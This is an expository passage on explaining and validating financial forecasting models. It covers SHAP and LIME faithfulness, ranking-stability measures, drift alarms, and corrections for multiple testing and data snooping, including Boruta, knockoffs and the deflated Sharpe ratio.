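SHAP constructs the contributions for each case so that their total matches the forecast. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that such methods therefore pass a check of the total trivially. This check can't show whether the explanation matches the model, because an invented set of contributions with the same total would also pass.

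Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures of explanation quality. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, then counted how often each measure rated the undamaged version as better. Guessing would be right half the time. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the total score of a random set of inputs with the effect of replacing them, was right 98.0% of the time, and the rebuilding test 96.7%. Infidelity was right 73.8% of the time overall but only 34.7% when the curves were shuffled. Sparseness and complexity, which measure how concentrated the scores are, were right only about a third of the time. A fund can run the same check by damaging one of its own explanations and seeing whether its chosen measure rates the original as better.

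### From a neural network to a short formula

Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, used SHAP to replace a neural network with a formula a person can read. They studied trade-by-trade data on ten Nasdaq stocks from June 2024, fitting on the first half and testing on the second. The network used the returns and signed volumes of the previous 20 trades to forecast the next return and signed volume. Signed volume is the size of a trade, positive if a buyer initiated it and negative if a seller did.

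The largest SHAP contributions came from the most recent trade, and contributions shrank quickly at longer lags. A recent purchase raised the forecasts of both the next return and the next signed volume, though the effect levelled off for large trades. The effect of the last return depended on the most recent trade. The network forecast further movement in the direction of the trade if the trade had not moved the price, and reduced or reversed that forecast if it had. Averages computed directly from the market data showed broadly the same patterns.

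Naviglio and Lillo wrote these patterns as

$$r_t = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \operatorname{sign}(v_{t-1})\big[C - B\tanh(\lambda |r_{t-1}|)\big] + u_t$$

where $r_t$ is the return, $v_{t-1}$ is the signed volume of the last trade and $u_t$ is the part that the model cannot forecast. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so the first tanh term represents the levelling-off effect of volume. The bracket is positive after a small price move, which continues the trade's direction, and negative after a large one, because $B$ is greater than $C$. A second equation of the same form forecasts signed volume. Each has six parameters, while the network has about 8,900.

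They also made a longer version that applies the same shapes to 20 lags, with the effects fading at each step. The next table shows the average out-of-sample R-squared across the ten stocks.

| Model | Lags | Return | Signed volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 20 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Neural network | 20 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Short formula | 1 | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Longer formula | 20 | 8.5% | 9.9% |

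These values are much higher than those for monthly returns, partly because the next trade is easier to forecast than the next month. The short formula forecast returns better than the network for seven of the ten stocks, while the network did better for Intel, Apple and Tesla. The longer formula forecast signed volume better than the network for every stock.

This is good evidence that SHAP helped the researchers find a useful model, but weaker evidence that it described the network faithfully. Naviglio and Lillo estimated the formula's parameters from market data, so the formula could forecast well even where it differed from the network. The formula's higher accuracy suggests that it did differ, perhaps by leaving out noise that the network had learned. Earlier research had also found that the effect of trades on prices levels off as trades get larger, so an expert might have written part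 of the formula without SHAP. A direct test of faithfulness would measure how closely the formula reproduces the network's forecasts, as Selbæk and Hammer did with their curves.

### When explainers disagree

In 2022 Krishna and colleagues showed that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods can give substantially different scores for the same trained model. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), they also found that practitioners could not reliably resolve the differences.

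Later financial studies have found that versions of SHAP agree closely with each other but less well with other methods. *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector* (García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno, 2025) compared interventional SHAP with the standard tree version on real credit data and got very similar results, even though the inputs were correlated. In the study of Chinese A-shares, SHAP and ablation agreed only moderately. Selbæk and Hammer found the same pattern in non-financial data, with almost no difference between the two versions of SHAP but a large gap between SHAP and LIME.

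Two explainers can share a mistake, so their agreement does not prove that either is right. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) correlates the LIME and SHAP contributions in four models of bond default and uses the result to measure how interpretable each model is. LIME's explanations of different models may also be more alike than they should be. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied both methods to sets of models with similar accuracy. LIME tended to name the same top input for every model, while SHAP's top input varied more. Neither method always got the direction right when an input changed.

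Two methods that are meant to calculate the same quantity should agree. For example, the permutation and kernel versions of SHAP, given the same model and comparison data, should converge as the number of samples grows. If they do not, at least one program is wrong. Selbæk and Hammer found such a fault while using LIME. Its standard software stores two copies of a regression's weights with opposite signs, and reading the wrong copy reversed every effect. They now check for this by running LIME on a model whose forecast is known to rise with one input. LIME can also fail because its simple model fits the complex one badly near the case being explained, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking that fit as well.

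In other cases the methods answer different questions. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish measurement errors from choices about what an explanation claims, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. They apply this distinction to the notices in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing a loan. One bank proposed using a type of Shapley value to choose the reasons. The purpose and form of the notice justified some of the choices in that procedure but did not settle others.

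A single score per input may also be the wrong kind of explanation for a time-series model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation of the whole model must show how variables affect one another over time, but leaves finding a method that does this as an open problem. In Naviglio and Lillo's network, the effect of the last return depended on the direction of the last trade, which a single score per input can hide.

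The choice of comparison can change an explanation completely. García-Céspedes and colleagues found that the SHAP explanation for a borrower depends on which other borrowers are in the portfolio. The same is true of stocks. Compared with the average stock, the one with a 1.7% forecast has a high forecast because of its momentum, while its V lowers the forecast. A portfolio manager might ask why the fund bought it instead of another stock with the same momentum but a V two standard deviations below average, and so a forecast of 1.2%. V explains the whole difference between these two forecasts, because the stocks have the same momentum. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but only the second answers the manager's question.

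## Stability across repeated runs, samples and market periods

Even an explanation that matches a model exactly can be unstable. An analyst who reruns the explainer, refits the model or waits a year may get a different ranking of inputs because of the random seed, the sample of months or a change in the market. Differences caused by the seed or the sample count against an explanation, because nothing about companies or investors has changed. A change in the market, however, may be exactly what the explanation should reveal. For example, a ranking that still puts momentum first is out of date if momentum has stopped predicting returns.

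Analysts can separate these sources by changing one thing at a time.

| What the analyst changes | What stays the same | Why the ranking may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's seed | Model and data | Random sampling inside the explainer |
| The seed used in fitting | Data | Arbitrary choices during fitting |
| The sample of months | Market period | Limited data |
| The market period | Fitting method | Limited data, a changed market, or both |

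Only a comparison across market periods can show that the market has changed, but feature rankings can also differ between periods because the data are limited. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the ranking varies within one period before comparing two. In a panel of stocks, this means resampling whole months. Stocks move together within a month, so resampling individual stocks would make the ranking look more stable than it is.

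### Three measures and a small case

Suppose the fund refits its model four times with different seeds, and M1 and M2 are now nearly identical. Each fit puts most of the momentum weight on one of them. The inputs rank as follows.

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| M2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| V | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Turnover | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The instability index of Man and Chan starts from the variance of each input's rank across runs, $V_j$. For the $k$ highest-ranked inputs, it is

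$$I = \sqrt{\frac{V_{(1)} + \dots + V_{(k)}}{k}}$$

The variance is 1 for M1 and M2 and 0 for the others, so the index over all four inputs is $\sqrt{2/4}$, or 0.71. An index of 0 would mean no rank changed. Random rankings would give about 1.1 for four inputs and about 11.5 for forty, so index values are comparable only between lists of the same length.

Kendall's W removes this dependence on length. ProofWiki's *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance* gives the formula for $m$ rankings of $n$ inputs as

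$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each input's total rank and the average total. The totals here are 8, 8, 8 and 16, so $S$ is 48 and W is 0.6. Identical rankings give 1. When the instability index covers every input, it carries the same information as W, since $I^2 = (1-W)(n^2-1)/12$.

Kendall's W is usually above zero even for random rankings. According to CBU statistics Wiki's *Two effect sizes*, the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of rankings, so W equals $1/m$ when that average is zero. If a firm compares feature rankings from only two periods, a W of 0.5 therefore means the rankings are uncorrelated.

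Many firms care less about the full ranking than about which inputs they keep. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed a measure for selected sets:

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f\,(1-\hat p_f)$$

Here $d$ is the number of candidates, $M$ the number of runs, $\hat p_f$ the share of runs that select input $f$, and $\bar k$ the average number selected. If the fund keeps the top two inputs, it selects V in every run, turnover in none, and M1 and M2 in half the runs each. The average of $s_f^2$ is 1/6, while random selection would give 1/4, so the stability is 1/3. This is poor on the scale that Nogueira and her co-authors borrowed from research on agreement between raters, which rates values below 0.40 as poor and those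 above 0.75 as excellent.

The denominator corrects for chance. Two random sets of 90 inputs out of 100 share 81 on average, which would look like strong agreement without the correction. Nogueira and colleagues checked 15 earlier measures against five requirements, including correction for chance and the ability to handle sets of different sizes, and found that none met all five. Their own measure meets them all, and it comes with a confidence interval and a test of whether two selection methods differ in stability.

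All three measures count the swap between M1 and M2 as a real change. If the fund treats its momentum inputs as one group, W and $\hat\Phi$ rise to 1 and the instability index falls to 0. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) examines scores that give credit for choosing a similar input. Over all 16,384 possible pairs of sets drawn from seven inputs, the adjusted scores differed strongly from the unadjusted one. An adjusted score suits a client who wants to know whether the fund relies on momentum, while a manager deciding which vendor's contract to renew needs the unadjusted score.

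### Man and Chan's comparison of MDA, LIME and SHAP

In 2020 Man and Chan used their index to compare permutation importance (MDA), LIME and SHAP on random forests. They tested two artificial datasets with 40 inputs each, public data on breast cancer and Boston house prices, and records from their own firm's trading strategy, running each explainer 100 times on the validation data. They used the permutation version of SHAP because TreeSHAP involves no random sampling, so its index would have been zero for a fixed forest. The comparison therefore measures noise that a fund with a tree model can avoid by using TreeSHAP.

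MDA was the least stable method on the artificial and public data. LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for the top-ranked inputs, but SHAP tended to be more stable on the artificial data when the list included most of the inputs. The two methods disagreed about which input mattered most in the artificial classification test. LIME ranked the same input first in all 100 runs, while SHAP ranked one other input first in about 80.

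Man and Chan also varied the number of repetitions used for each score from 1 to 1,000. The index fell as repetitions increased, but it reached zero only on the Boston data. On the other three datasets, the methods did not settle on one set of inputs, even after Man and Chan removed the redundant inputs from the artificial data. They concluded that the substitution effect could not fully explain this. Near-ties might be another cause, since half the artificial inputs were noise with almost equal scores, and such inputs can keep changing rank long after the important ones have settled.

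Greater stability did not generally improve forecasts. Except on the Boston data, Man and Chan found no evidence that more repetitions improved accuracy, and forecasts were about equally accurate whichever of the three methods chose the inputs.

The trading test used 464 trades from 2013 to 2019 and 153 inputs, such as implied and realised market volatility. Man and Chan trained a random forest on the trades before 2018 to predict whether a trade would make money. From January 2018 to October 2019, the strategy skipped any trade that the forest predicted would lose money. In the version with selected inputs, they kept the 24 inputs with above-average LIME scores.

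| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no filter | 0.36 | 5.6% |
| Filter using all 153 inputs | 0.74 | 9.7% |
| Filter using 24 selected inputs | 0.83 | 10.5% |

The two filtered results are averages over 100 forests with different seeds. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation in fitting, but the results still cover only 22 months of market history. Over that period, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.7. The differences between the three versions have smaller standard errors because the versions share many trades, but a Sharpe ratio gain of 0.09 from selecting inputs is still too small to be good evidence that selection helps. Most of the improvement came from the filter, which worked nearly as well with all the inputs.

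The small number of trades is another reason for caution. If the 464 trades were spread evenly over the years, about 120 fell in the test period. Selection raised the forest's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9%, which would be about nine more correct calls. The test illustrates well how to use selected inputs, but it is weak evidence that selection helps.

### A stable ranking of compressed inputs

Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, tested models trained on a dataset of 590,540 online transactions. They drew 30 subsamples of 200 test transactions, ranked the inputs by SHAP in each, and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed. W was 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.50 for an LSTM, a neural network that processes events in sequence. The LSTM's score corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.48 between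 subsamples.

The SHAP algorithm also differed between models. For the LSTM, rankings from two such algorithms had a correlation of only 0.49, so the choice of algorithm may account for part of the LSTM's low score. The test did not refit the models. XGBoost's 0.99 means that one fitted model ranked the inputs similarly on different batches of transactions, but a refitted model might rank them differently.

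A third model, a graph neural network that links transactions sharing a card or merchant, had a perfect W of 1.000. It compresses 431 inputs into 64 numbers before its final layers make the forecast, and the SHAP values ranked those numbers. An investigator who learns that the 17th number matters most still doesn't know whether the model responded to the amount, the merchant or the time of day. Uddin and Aziz acknowledge that the score does not describe the original inputs, but they still call it suitable for documentation under SR 11-7. They chose the cut-off for suitability, a W above 0.7, themselves, as neither SR 11-7 nor its 2026 replacement sets one.

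### Whether first place is real

A stability score summarises a whole list, but a portfolio manager may only want to know whether the top input really belongs there. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test for this. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the top input passes if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\tilde\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \tilde\sigma_2^2/n_2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

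where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two average scores, $\tilde\sigma_1$ and $\tilde\sigma_2$ the standard deviations of the individual samples behind them, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of samples. For an error rate $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is 1.96. The full test compares the winner with every other input and allows for the fact that the analyst picked it after seeing the scores. The procedure then moves to second place, and so on until an input fails.

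The same formula gives the number of samples needed to confirm a ranking. If momentum scores 0.50, V scores 0.44, and single samples have a standard deviation of 0.4, confirming the order takes about 340 samples of each. If V scored 0.49, it would take more than 12,000 of each.

Goldwasser and Hooker applied the test to SHAP explanations of neural networks. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they could not verify even the top input at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the cases. For many loan decisions, the main reason given may therefore change if the lender reruns the program.

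Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking the order stays clear from run to run. They run the explainer 50 times on a case and estimate the distribution of each input's score. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. The explanation is $k$-stable if every pair among its top $k$ inputs is at least 0.9 apart, and $k$ is the largest number for which this holds. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, 0.9 means that the averages differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. This is a stricter standard than Goldwasser and Hooker's, because more samples reduce the error in an average but not the spread of single runs.

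Conti and colleagues found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME on the four datasets they tested, whereas Man and Chan found the opposite for top-ranked inputs. The conflict probably has more to do with settings than with the methods, because Conti and colleagues studied single cases and used settings that made SHAP almost free of randomness on two of the datasets. They also point out that an unfaithful method can score perfectly on stability, since a program that gave inputs fixed scores in alphabetical order would never change its ranking.

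Neither test covers what happens when a fund refits its model. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula also assumes independent samples, so a fund ranking inputs across thousands of stocks should first average the scores within each month, then use the number of months, not stocks, as the sample size.

### Rankings in calm markets and crises

Several studies report that the most important inputs differ with market conditions. In *RegimeFolio* (2025), momentum indicators dominated the SHAP rankings when volatility was low, while volatility measures became crucial in crises. The paper cites these patterns to support using a separate model for each regime. However, SHAP values depend on the inputs' values as well as on the model. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation in momentum adds 0.6 percentage points to a forecast, and the same increase in a volatility measure, V, adds 0.5. Their average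 absolute SHAP values are about 0.48 and 0.40. If a crisis widens the spread of V across stocks by half, V's average rises to about 0.60, above momentum's, although neither the model nor the relation between V and returns has changed.

In *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk*, Li and Wang (2026) fitted separate XGBoost models to three periods of US data, using inputs from stock options to predict the return over the next 21 trading days. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

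| Period | Top input | Walk-forward R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Options' sensitivity to volatility, weighted by open contracts | −4.9% |
| 2020–2022 | Number of option contracts | −7.9% |
| 2023–2026 | Implied volatility of calls that pay off only if the share rises | 1.3% |

The model forecast worse than a constant in two of the three periods, so its highest-ranked input reveals little about the market. The importance scores are also suspiciously large. Shuffling the contract count in 2020–2022 lowered the R-squared by 0.207, which is hard to reconcile with the model's lack of walk-forward accuracy. Li and Wang left the question of whether the rankings depend on the choice of model for later work.

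The regressions give better evidence of a changing market. The "smirk" is the gap in implied volatility between puts that pay off only if the share falls and calls near the current price. A steep smirk used to precede low returns, but its coefficient for next-month returns shrank from −0.023 in 2015–2019 to −0.006 in 2023–2026. Judging by the reported t-statistics, the difference is almost three standard errors, more than chance would normally produce. Two other option signals were significant in all three periods.

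*KASPER* (2025) reports Shapley values with error margins in three market regimes. The value for the gap between opening and closing prices was 0.016 ± 0.014 in the first regime, 0.039 ± 0.017 in the second and 0.083 ± 0.021 in the third. If the margins are standard errors, the rise from the first regime to the third is about 2.7 standard errors, but the rise from the first to the second is only about one. The margins probably reflect only random sampling in the explainer, so the real uncertainty is larger.

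*Time-varying neural network for stock return prediction* (2020) found visibly lower importance for all its inputs during the crises of 2000–2002 and 2008–2009. A chart of each input's percentage share of importance would hide such a decline, because the shares always add up to 100%. *Online learning techniques for prediction of temporal tabular datasets with regime changes* (2023) links high volatility to unstable relations between inputs and stock returns in data from the hedge fund Numerai. It uses the same dataset to identify volatile periods, so part of the link may come from the method.

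### Setting an alarm

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, tracked importance month by month for an XGBoost model of US stocks. They trained it on 1995–2009 and followed its 30 inputs from 2012 to 2023. Each input's share in month $t$ is

$$P_{j,t} = \frac{A_{j,t}}{\sum_k A_{k,t}}$$

where $A_{j,t}$ is its average absolute SHAP value across stocks. The model never changed, so movements in the shares came from the stocks' characteristics. They cannot show that investors had begun to reward something different.

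Kim and colleagues also describe earlier work on monitoring. Lundberg and co-authors divided a model's forecast error among its inputs and tracked each input's contribution over time to identify which one caused a decline in accuracy. Mougan and co-authors compared the current distribution of SHAP values with past distributions. Jenett and co-authors studied real estate investment trusts, which own property and trade like shares, and found that the importance of key variables changed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the COVID-19 pandemic.

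A firm can turn the shares into an alarm by comparing each month with the average share $\bar P_j$ in a reference period:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big|P_{j,t} - \bar P_j\big|$$

If turnover gains ten percentage points and momentum loses ten, $D_t$ is 10%. The firm should compare against a fixed period, so that slow drift also triggers the alarm, and should count near-copies such as M1 and M2 as one input. To set the threshold, the firm can calculate $D_t$ for past months in which the model worked acceptably and choose a level that few of them exceeded.

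The threshold has to allow for repeated checks. If 5% of normal months exceed it and months are independent, the firm has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. If only 1% exceed it, the chance is 11%. With a separate alarm for each of 30 inputs, the firm would get about 18 false alarms a year at the 5% level.

After an alarm, the analyst can rerun the explainer with new seeds, check the data feeds, and see whether inputs have moved outside their usual range. Loss contributions show whether the change has hurt the forecasts, but they require realised returns and take a long time to become conclusive. Over 12 months of a single index, chance alone moves an input's correlation with returns by about 0.3 in either direction, roughly five times momentum's correlation of 0.06. SHAP shares are available immediately but cannot show whether the model is still right, so a firm needs both.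 If the firm responds by retraining a trading algorithm, European rules may require a new test.

### Overlapping windows

If a firm refits a model on a 120-month window that moves forward one month at a time, consecutive fits share 119 months of data, so their feature rankings would be similar even if every input were useless. Many firms still present a steady ranking from rolling-window refits as evidence of a reliable model. When Kim and colleagues searched for past periods that resembled the present, they excluded any whose window overlapped the current window.

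The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a score that averages independent monthly values. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of the score in one window of $N$ months, moving the window by $h$ months changes the score by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2h}{N}}, \qquad h \le N$$

Suppose a feature's score is the average of independent monthly values over a rolling 120-month window, and σ is the standard deviation of that score. The change in the score then has a standard deviation of 0.13σ after one month, 0.45σ after a year and 1.41σ once the windows no longer overlap. The score therefore looks about eleven times steadier from month to month than between separate decades. Ten yearly refits on ten-year windows cover only 19 years, which is too short for two separate windows. The confidence interval of Nogueira and colleagues also requires independent runs, so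 it would be too narrow for these overlapping refits.

Overlap between successive windows can also hide a real change. A year after momentum stops working, nine-tenths of a ten-year window still comes from the years when it worked. Likewise, an input that ranks highly because of one lucky year will keep the benefit for a decade.

Separate time windows share no data, but they leave few comparisons. A firm with a short history can instead simulate returns in which the inputs' true weights never change, refit the model on the same overlapping windows, and record how much the feature ranking moves. If the real ranking moved no more than the simulated ones, its movement is not evidence that the market changed.

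## Ruling out chance and leaked information

An explanation can match the model and stay the same from run to run, yet describe an input that has no relation to future returns. Turnover was such an input in the comparison of SHAP and SAGE. It correlated with returns in the data by chance, so the model gave it a large weight and would give it a similar one if refitted with a new seed. An input is just as worthless if its historical values contain information that investors did not have at the time. Checking the explanation won't reveal either problem, so the firm has to examine how it searched for inputs and assembled the data.

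### Two hundred useless inputs

Suppose a fund tests 200 candidate inputs, all useless, by their correlation with next month's return on an index. A single test at the 5% level requires a t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) above 1.96 in absolute value. A useless input passes by chance one time in twenty, so about ten of the 200 will pass.

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 200 tests and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.025% per test, which requires a t-statistic of about 3.7. The chance that even one useless input passes is then at most 5%.

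The correction also removes real inputs. Over 420 months, an input with a true correlation of 0.063, like momentum in the earlier example, has an expected t-statistic of 0.063 × √420, or 1.3. It would pass the ordinary test about one time in four and the corrected test about one time in a hundred. The fund would need about 280 years of monthly index returns for momentum's expected t-statistic to reach the corrected threshold. Tests across thousands of stocks have more power, but a stricter threshold still rejects more real inputs along with the false ones.

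A milder approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted inputs that are useless. The Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli (BHY) method sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{M\,c(M)}\,q, \qquad c(M) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the fund will tolerate. It accepts the first $k$ inputs. In a worked example by Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, ten factors all pass individually at the 5% level. Bonferroni keeps three of them and BHY keeps six.

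### How many published factors are real

Harvey and colleagues applied these corrections to the academic literature. They collected 316 factors from 313 papers, including some working papers. Researchers had discovered about one factor a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year by the end of the sample. With 316 tests, Bonferroni requires a t-statistic of 3.78, and BHY requires 2.78 for a false discovery rate of 5%. Harvey and colleagues estimated that 71% of the factors researchers had tried never appeared in print, and accounting for these failed tests raises the BHY threshold to 3.18. They recommended a t-statistic above 3.0 for any new factor, with a somewhat lower threshold for one derived from theory, and argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

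Later replications disagree, partly because they treat small companies differently. Hou, Xue and Zhang re-ran 452 published anomalies (patterns in returns that standard theory does not explain). Of these, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96 and 82% failed to reach 2.78, according to Zheng (2026) in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) reports that researchers can reproduce almost all the findings, and notes that Hou, Xue and Zhang gave less weight to the very smallest companies. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2021), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, found that most factors replicate and work in new data from 93 countries.

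Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, made the most direct reply to Harvey and colleagues. A useless predictor has an absolute t-statistic above 2 about 5% of the time, so

$$\text{share of findings that are false} \;\le\; \frac{5\%}{\Pr(|t|>2)}$$

The denominator is the share of all tested predictors that exceed 2, including those never published. Chen estimated it from 29,000 strategies that a computer generated blindly from accounting data. A third of them exceeded 2, so at most 15% of findings are false, provided that researchers with theories do at least as well as blind search. A refined version of the bound gives 9%, which rises to 18% when larger companies count for more and the test adjusts for market exposure.

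Chen also showed that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply a similarly low rate of false findings. They reached a harsher conclusion because they treated "insignificant" as "false". The momentum input with an expected t-statistic of 1.3, for example, is real but nearly always fails the test. Chen's argument is stronger, but his bound applies to published predictors. It is of little use to a fund that has just tested 200 ideas of its own, because nobody knows how many of those are real. Even for the factors researchers have tried, that share can't be determined from published results. *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022) found that those results fit about equally well whether 1% or two thirds of all predictors are false.

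### Returns that shrink after publication

A real predictor can still stop working. McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 published predictors and found that returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. The first figure includes any part of the original result that was due to luck. The further fall suggests that investors read the research and traded on it. However, *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that chance or changes in risk, trading costs or the sample can produce the same pattern.

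The newest estimates are even lower. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published anomalies, each as a portfolio that buys one group of stocks and shorts another. The table shows the median monthly return before trading costs. The right-hand column covers only companies both among the 3,000 largest and within the top 90% of total market value.

| Period | All stocks | Without the smallest companies |
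|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Chen and Welch also measured how much of the remaining difference between anomalies was luck. If every anomaly were worthless, the variance of their t-statistics would be about 1. Among larger companies after 2005 it was 1.09, so only 1 − 1/1.09, or about 8%, of the variance reflected real differences. After they adjusted for luck, the best anomaly's return fell from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. Profitability was the only category with a good median return, while momentum and value earned almost nothing.

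Chen's two findings are compatible, since the first is about whether the original results were true and the second is about whether trading on them still makes money. Chen and Welch tested each characteristic alone, not in models that combine many of them, so momentum could still be a useful input to such a model. But a high t-statistic over fifty years is weak support for using an input today. A fund should also report the result for the years since the input became well known, using only stocks it can trade.

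### Shuffled placebo inputs

A placebo input is one that the analyst knows to be useless. Boruta, a selection program that Miron Kursa and Witold Rudnicki published in 2010, makes a placebo from every candidate:

1. Copy each input and shuffle the copy's values, which breaks any link with returns.
2. Fit a random forest to the real inputs and the shuffled copies together.
3. Find the highest importance score among the copies.
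4. Give a real input one "hit" if it scores higher than that.
5. Repeat with new shuffles. Accept inputs with far more hits than a coin toss would produce, reject those with far fewer, and continue until the rest are clear or the time runs out.

With 200 candidates, 20 runs and a 1% error rate corrected for the number of candidates, an input needs at least 19 hits.

Repeating the test doesn't rule out coincidence, because every run uses the same history of returns. An input that matched those returns by chance will keep beating the shuffled copies. If useless inputs are as likely as shuffled copies to match the returns by chance, the best of 200 useless inputs has about an even chance of beating the typical best copy, so Boruta will quite often accept at least one useless input.

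Shuffling individual rows is also too lenient a test in a panel of stocks. It breaks up the common movement within each month, so the shuffled copies are less likely than real inputs to correlate strongly with returns by luck. A fund can instead leave the inputs alone and reverse the sign of every stock's market-adjusted return in randomly chosen months. If the inputs are useless and returns are roughly symmetric, this altered history is as plausible as the real one. The fund then reruns its whole search, including any tuning, on several hundred altered histories. If the best result is at least as good as the real one in 30% of them, the real result is poor evidence that the inputs predict returns.

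### Model-X knockoffs

Knockoffs are placebos that keep their relations to the other inputs. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues designed the "model-X" version, which works with any forecasting model. If $X$ is the set of inputs and $\tilde X$ the set of knockoffs, swapping any group of inputs $S$ with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X)$$

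The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how the inputs vary together and draw a knockoff for each one, without looking at returns.
2. Fit one model to the inputs and knockoffs together, and let $W_j$ be input $j$'s importance minus its knockoff's importance.
3. Find the smallest positive threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

4. Keep every input with $W_j$ of at least $\tau$.

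A useless input is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. If 30 inputs have differences above the threshold and two have differences below its negative, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. A fund that accepts a 10% rate keeps all 30 inputs.

The method guarantees that the expected share of useless inputs among those kept is at most $q$, even in a small sample and whatever the relation between inputs and returns. The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the inputs and that observations are independent. Neither assumption holds in markets. Analysts must estimate the distribution, and observations are dependent because volatile months cluster and stocks move together.

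Knockoffs are awkward for a short list in two other ways. With $q$ at 10%, the ratio cannot be low enough unless at least ten inputs pass, so a fund with three real inputs will usually end up with none. "Useless" here also means adding nothing once the other inputs are known, so M1 and M2, the identical momentum measures, both count as useless, and the fund would have to test them as a group.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

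David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) corrects the result of a trading test for the number of strategies tried. It first estimates the best Sharpe ratio to expect from $N$ useless strategies:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\Big[(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) + g\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, $g$ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), $e$ is about 2.718 and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It then compares the winner with that benchmark:

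$$DSR = \Phi\left[\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{\kappa-1}{4}SR^2}}\right]$$

$T$ is the number of returns, and $s$ and $\kappa$ are their skewness and kurtosis, which describe lopsidedness and extreme values. Each Sharpe ratio is for one period, such as a month. The result is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of $SR_0$ would have produced a lower Sharpe ratio than the one observed. Analysts usually require at least 0.95.

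Suppose the fund's best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over ten years of normally distributed monthly returns, and the trials' results vary only as much as chance would make them.

| Number of trials | Best annual Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The same strategy passes easily if the analyst reports ten trials but fails if the analyst admits to 200. Very similar strategies should count as fewer trials, so the fund also has to judge how many of the trials were really different.

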